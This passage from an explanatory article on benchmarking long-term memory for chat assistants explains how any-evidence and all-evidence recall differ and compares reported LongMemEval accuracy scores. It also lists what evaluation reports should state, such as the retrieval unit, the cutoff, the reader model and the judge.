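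$$P(\text{any})=1-(1-p)^m\qquad\qquad P(\text{all})=p^m$$

| Evidence sessions | Any-evidence recall | Mean recall | All-evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Questions that need more evidence are harder to answer, but any-evidence recall is higher on them. Suppose 40% of the questions have one evidence session, 40% have two and 20% have three, and a retriever finds each session independently with probability 0.8. It scores 0.90 on any-evidence recall, 0.80 on the average fraction of evidence retrieved and 0.68 on all-evidence recall. If the reader answers 90% of questions correctly when it has all the evidence and 30% when it doesn't, its accuracy will be 0.71.

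Real evidence sessions aren't independent, so the gap can be smaller or larger than independence would imply. It was wide on Huang and colleagues' multi-session questions, but it narrows when retrieval is nearly perfect. In hyperb1iss' *LongMemEval Results*, one run on all 500 questions retrieved at least one evidence session in the top five for 100% of questions, and mean recall was 96.96%. If each question with missing evidence lacked one of two sessions, about 30 questions would be affected, and all-evidence recall would be about 94%.

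Scoring by session instead of by turn also makes the task easier. Grove, another memory product, reports any-evidence recall@5 of 99.36% on the 470 questions that have an answer, so it missed three. At that level, the measure can no longer distinguish between good retrievers.

Even a low recall score can overstate how well a retriever works when there are few candidates. Without reranking, MemPalace's session-level recall@10 on LoCoMo is 60.3%, but ten sessions chosen at random would include a given evidence session 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the conversation.

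### LongMemEval accuracy in 2026

Answer accuracy on LongMemEval-S has risen substantially, mostly in companies' tests of their own products. Emergence AI's *SOTA on LongMemEval with RAG* gives earlier results of 52% for a simple RAG system and 60–64% for GPT-4o with the whole history in its prompt. A model that guessed without any history got 18.8%, partly because some questions list the possible answers, such as which of three people graduated first.

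The table shows more recent figures. Those for Mastra and Mem0 come from MemPalace's notes and from Dey and Viradecha, respectively, and Mem0's is presumably answer accuracy:

| Reported by | Date | Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | 60.2% |
| He and colleagues, plain RAG | 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 77.6% |
| Mem0 | April 2026 | not stated | 93.4% |
| CortexDB | by August 2026 | Claude | 93.8% |
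| Chanhnourack | 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.8% |
| Mastra | by April 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 94.9% |
| Chanhnourack | 2026 | Claude Opus | 95.8% |

The top five systems' scores are too close to rank. For a score of 95% on 500 questions, the margin of error is about 2 points. *LongMemEval*'s judge also disagreed with human experts on up to 3% of answers, which is more than half of the roughly 5% that these systems get wrong.

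The scores also depend on how each system generates its answers, not only on its memory. CortexDB uses a separate prompt for each type of question, and for the two hardest types it generates extra answers and takes a majority vote. Lv and colleagues' system answered only 60.2% of questions correctly despite a recall@5 of 94.7%, so a good part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably comes from the readers and their prompts.

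Some vendors' wording makes it hard to tell which score they are reporting. Supermemory's research page, as of July 2026, advertises "97% Overall Recall@20 with aggregation, GPT-4o answering". Recall can be calculated without an answering model, so the 97% is probably answer accuracy with 20 retrieved items. If so, it is higher than the 92.4% that GPT-4o reached in 2024 when given only the labelled evidence. An explanation of "aggregation" would help readers judge the result.

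### What a report should state

To let others interpret both scores, a report should give:

- The definition of recall. The retriever in the example above scores 0.90 or 0.68 on the same results.
- The unit, meaning whether a hit is a session, a turn or a rewritten entry, and how the evaluator matched rewritten entries to the labels. Lv and colleagues' plain dense search scored 71.8% on LongMemEval-S, apparently with the same embedding model that gave MemPalace 96.6%. A different unit or definition could account for the gap.
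- The cutoff $k$ for the score, and the number of items that reached the reader. In RealMem these were 10 or 20 and 5. In All-Mem's default setup they were 5 and 16.
- The number of candidates, because a search that returns the whole collection always has perfect recall. Even for LongMemEval-S the counts vary. Grove gives roughly 40 sessions per question, pgmnemo, a memory extension for the PostgreSQL database, gives 47.7, and Lv and colleagues give 50.2.
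- The tokens passed to the reader. Mem0 argues that a test which allows 50,000 tokens of memory in every prompt doesn't reflect the budgets of real products. In AgentMemBench, dense search used about 5,100 tokens per question on average and the window of recent turns about 300, so the comparison covers both the search method and the amount of text.
- The reader and its prompt. Changing only the reader moved Graph Memory from first place to last in RealMem.
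- The judge and its grading rules. In a check on 650 answers from *OmniMemBench*, human graders gave an average of 0.91 on questions with a false premise. GLM-5.2 gave 0.92 and another judge, Kimi-K2.5, gave 0.58.
- Accuracy after retrieval success and after failure, preferably by all-evidence recall. A system can reach 80% accuracy with $h=0.80$, $a_1=0.95$ and $a_0=0.20$, or with $h=0.98$, $a_1=0.81$ and $a_0=0.20$. The first needs a better retriever and the second a better reader.

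The last item needs a separate line for questions that have no answer, because a system that finds nothing can score well on them. In OmniMemBench, a baseline that kept only the latest 32,000 tokens of the conversation scored 0.96 on these questions and 0.08 on questions about a single fact.

There are also good reasons to publish retrieval scores alone. An answer test on LongMemEval takes at least 1,000 model calls, one to answer each question and one to grade it, and the result can change when a provider updates or withdraws either model. A retrieval test needs no grading model, and anyone with the same data and code can repeat it. pgmnemo's test protocol identifies the data file by its checksum and requires developers to label any deviation. A developer choosing a search component to use with a different reader also needs retrieval scores.

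All-evidence recall by turn would be more informative for that purpose than the any-evidence session scores that many projects publish. LongMemEval already has the turn labels, so computing the stricter score would take almost no extra work.
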